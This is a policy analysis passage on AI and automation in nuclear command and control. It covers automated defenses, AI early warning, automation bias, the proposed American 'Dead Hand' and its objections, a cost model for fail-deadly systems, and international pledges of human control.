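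The most dangerous part of automated defense may be its link to nuclear warning. A fault in shared software could make the guns at three command sites fire at birds. If the defense automatically reports each engagement to the nuclear warning system, leaders could see what looks like a coordinated attack on their command system.

Governments can reduce these risks by limiting what the defense may do on its own. It could fire automatically only at small, slow objects within a few kilometers, never across a border, and need a person's approval to fire at anything larger. Human analysts could review its reports before they count as nuclear warning. Requiring approval might let a cruise missile through while an operator hesitates.

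Negotiations on autonomous weapons have focused on battlefield effects that could violate the laws of war and have paid noticeably less attention to nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. In November 2026, UN talks ended with a commitment to develop regulations for autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

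### Automated warning and decision support

The US military already uses partly automated systems to detect and track missiles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how artificial intelligence could reduce false alarms. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect when a broken sensor is producing strange readings. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile.

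Detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which Agahi points out requires political and military context that the software may lack. If drones had just destroyed a radar, the software would also have to interpret missing data in a situation unlike any in its records.

People may also trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose a warning center has 100 false alarms a year and its staff believe one of them. New software cuts the false alarms to ten, but the staff now check less carefully and believe two. The center is then more dangerous even though its software is more accurate.

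Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, worries about software that goes beyond warning and gives a president a list of possible nuclear responses. The president would still choose, but would have only minutes to question the options an algorithm had selected. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants to keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets and wants states to keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. That separation would prevent a software error from launching a weapon directly, but the error could still mislead whoever holds launch authority.

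### The case for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the best-known American proposal for automated launch in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning and destroy critical parts of the command system before a larger attack.

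Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to automation:

- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It would then have to accept the deaths of many Americans, and perhaps of its leaders, before retaliating.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent.
- It could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had equally little time, and hope that shared danger would lead to arms control.

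Lowther and McGiffin found drawbacks in all the other options they considered and suggested that an AI system might be necessary. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and the system would detect an attack, choose the appropriate response and order it. Perimeter, by contrast, passes authority to a duty crew under set conditions. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI was "no panacea" and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever solution the country chose.

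Lowther and McGiffin (2024) describe the system in more detail in their sequel, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They propose that each new president work through a set of attack scenarios with advisers in peacetime and select a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the earlier choice that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorize the selected response itself. In a crisis, a president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary about the switch.

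To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would perform each function, and all would have to agree before the system passed the result on. If they disagreed, a person would step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up.

The manual mode is much easier to justify than the automatic one. Presidents do not normally take part in the military's nuclear exercises, so a president could face the decision without having practiced it. Rehearsing the scenarios would help even without AI.

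The proposal is poorly suited to drone attacks. It was justified by the threat from fast nuclear missiles, and its automatic mode responds to incoming weapons detected by sensors. Small drones launched near Washington might kill the president without those sensors detecting them. Lowther and McGiffin did mention a Russian cruise missile launcher disguised as a shipping container, which resembles the trucks in Operation Spider's Web. A system that had to respond to such attacks would need much broader launch conditions, which would make false activation more likely.

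### Objections to automated launch

Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019) summarized the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin replied in 2024 that the president would make the decisions beforehand, so AI would have no decision-making authority. But the system would still decide whether an attack was real and which scenario it resembled, and these are the judgments most likely to be wrong.

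Requiring several algorithms to agree helps less than it seems to. If three algorithms each raise a false alarm in 1 percent of ambiguous cases, and their errors are independent, all three will do so in one case in a million. If a shared cause, such as the same faulty satellite data, makes all three raise a false alarm in just 0.1 percent of cases, the rate rises to about one in a thousand. Requiring agreement also makes a missed attack more likely. Three independent algorithms that each detect 95 percent of real attacks will agree on only about 86 percent of them, and the rest would go to a person who may already have been killed in the decapitation strike.

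Data are also scarce. Software can learn what a missile launch looks like because militaries have recorded many of them, but nobody has recorded a nuclear attack on a modern command system. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged in 2019 that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practice nuclear war this way.

They find some reassurance in the roughly three dozen accidents involving American nuclear weapons since 1950, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. That record is better evidence about the locks and switches inside a bomb than about software that interprets an enemy's actions. Even for bombs, 36 accidents without a nuclear explosion are statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 8 percent per accident.

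Hacking could cause either kind of failure. Kimball warns that AI would give attackers more ways into the command system and that they could corrupt the data it relies on. An enemy might use such access to stop retaliation, and a third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight might feed the system false evidence of an attack. An attacker could also fool human officers, but would find it hard to fool many of them in exactly the same way.

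Political control is a separate problem, because the system could work correctly and still produce a result no leader wants. A president might select a response soon after taking office and face a very different situation three years later. An adversary might apologize for an accidental launch, or offer a ceasefire after a single explosion. If the president died after switching the system to automatic, a successor would need a reliable way to switch it off through communications that the attack had damaged.

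Supporters can reply that the loss of control is partly intended, since a threat that nobody can cancel may be more believable. The survey experiments with British participants gave this idea limited support. But if nobody could cancel the response, a mistake would be impossible to correct.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that people focus too much on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. Few governments seem tempted to automate launch, but the commander of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was already "integral" to the command's mission of analyzing data.

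### When a fail-deadly system would be worthwhile

The launch-or-wait model can cover a fail-deadly system with a small change. For a given crisis, *q* is now the chance of a real decapitation attempt, and *e* is the chance that the system activates falsely. As before, *s* is the chance that command survives, *L* the loss from failing to retaliate and *F* the loss from a mistaken launch.

Without the system, the expected loss from failing to retaliate is *q*(1 − *s*)*L*. A system that made retaliation certain would remove that loss but add an expected loss of *eF* from false activation. It is therefore worthwhile only if

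*eF* < *q*(1 − *s*)*L*

Suppose *F* = 10*L*, *q* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.6. The system's benefit to its owner is then 0.004*L* and its harm is 10*eL*, so the benefit exceeds the harm only if *e* is below 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. A real attempt must therefore be more than 25 times as likely as a false activation.

The table gives the highest acceptable chance of false activation for other values, with *F* still equal to 10*L*.

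| Chance that command survives | *q* = 0.0001 | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 60 percent | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 |
| 0 percent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Leaders who follow this reasoning would switch the system on only in a severe crisis, as Lowther and McGiffin suggest. But a crisis may make false activation more likely, because sensors fail, communications break down and both sides move their forces.

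Proving that a system is safe enough would be very hard. To show with 95 percent confidence that *e* is below 0.0004, engineers would need about 7,500 realistic trials with no false activations. Perimeter's four decades without an accidental launch provide far less evidence than that, and people were part of the system.

The model leaves out deterrence, which is the main reason to build such a system. Suppose that being attacked is as bad as a mistaken launch, and that the system cuts the chance of an attempt from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The acceptable chance of false activation then rises from 0.0004 to 0.0054, or about 1 in 185. This benefit exists only if the adversary knows about the system, believes it works, and was not already deterred by the fear of ordinary retaliation.

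The model also leaves out harm to other countries. If leaders counted deaths there, *F* might be 100*L* instead of 10*L*, and *e* would have to be below 1 in 25,000.

For drones, the harm from turning a conventional attack into a nuclear war matters more than either omission. If that harm exceeds *L*, the system is worse than no system, even if it never activates falsely, unless it deters enough attacks to compensate. Perimeter avoids this problem by requiring nuclear explosions, but this means it would not respond to a conventional decapitation strike.

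Predelegation also weakens negative control, but an officer with advance authority can wait, look for other evidence and notice that no nuclear weapon has exploded. A government could reduce the risk of an unauthorized launch by requiring two officers to agree and by limiting their authority to cases where nuclear explosions have occurred and no successor can be reached.

### Pledges of human control

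By late 2026, all five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) had said that people would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the wording of their statements differed in important ways.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper for the NPT conference, 2022 | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge |
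| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
| US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision | Policy statement in law |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Not binding |
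| Russian report for the NPT conference, May 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment | National statement |
| American report for the same conference | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | National statement |

The 2022 pledge covers warning and analysis because it includes the word "informing". The Biden-Xi statement covers only the final decision, so it would allow software to prepare everything the leader sees. An article in War on the Rocks argues that ruling out an AI that takes over nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of unintended launches.

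Hays notes that the American provision is a statement of policy, not a detailed ban. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced a bill that would require human oversight of every process that informs or executes a nuclear launch. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, suggests that such a law could also build confidence with China.

A UN resolution revealed a gap between what governments promise and what they will accept from others. The General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure it. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear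 Nexus* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Three of the opponents had made almost the same promise in 2022, so they probably objected to international scrutiny more than to human control. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American warning about a "global governance regime", but the US gave that warning to explain its vote against a broader resolution on military AI. It had supported a similar text a year earlier.

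Diplomacy made little progress in 2026. The NPT conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row and failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine of those states had boycotted the UN meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

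None of these documents sets a test for human control. Podvig's imagined officer, who turns a key whenever a red light comes on, might meet their requirements, and so might an officer with predelegated authority, because both are human. The national pledges do not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and North Korea threatens automatic retaliation in its law. The pledges also do not restrict automated defenses against conventional drones.

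Rules on automated response are also harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a state could change its launch software without any outward sign. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore recommends that states limit themselves instead of relying on agreements that others cannot check. Kimball proposes that nuclear states report regularly to a standing group of government experts. The reports could not prove compliance, but governments would have to explain what they mean by human control.

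### Remedies that do not automate launch

A government can gain most of the benefit of a fail-deadly system by making its command system harder to destroy. In the earlier example, raising the chance that command survives from 60 to 95 percent cuts the expected loss from failing to retaliate from 0.004*L* to 0.0005*L*. This achieves seven-eighths of the reduction that a perfect fail-deadly system would, without adding any risk of false activation.

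Mobile command posts and redundant communication links, preferably of different kinds, are the most direct ways to ensure that leaders can still send orders after an attack. Lowther and McGiffin's suggestion of mobile missiles addresses a different problem, because surviving missiles still require a launch order. Crews have to practice moving the command posts in peacetime, or a sudden departure in a crisis may look like preparation for war.

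More time to decide would help too. Lowther and McGiffin's main objection to waiting is that millions of people might die in a nuclear first strike before the country responded. This objection is much weaker for an attack by conventional drones, since a delay of several hours would lead to few additional deaths unless nuclear weapons followed. A government could announce that it would not use nuclear weapons solely because conventional weapons had destroyed a radar or killed a leader. It would give up some deterrence, but its officers would have clearer instructions during an attack. Ordinary shelters and well-rehearsed succession plans would make that policy easier to follow.

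Separating nuclear from conventional systems would make it clearer what an attacker meant to hit. It would also be expensive, and Kimball reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate the two further. With separate systems, an enemy that could identify the purely nuclear links would know which to attack in a decapitation strike. A state could start by separating the systems that matter most for warning and leave the rest shared.

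States could also agree not to attack one another's nuclear command systems. Two existing agreements are partial precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. Their agreement covers sites such as reactors and fuel plants but not command centers.

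A similar agreement on command systems would be harder to reach. Governments would have to reveal which sites they wanted to protect, or leave some off the list. Their plans for conventional war depend on attacking radars and communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and they would have to give up those attacks. An enemy could also use the protected label to shield ordinary military activities. An agreement between the United States and Russia would not have bound Ukraine when it attacked the radar at Armavir.

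A narrower agreement might be more realistic. States could promise not to attack a few early-warning radars and satellites, and to consult at once if one stopped working. Nobody could verify in advance that they would keep the promise in a war. But a leader whose radar had failed would have an established channel for asking why, and a rival not planning a nuclear attack would have a strong reason to answer.
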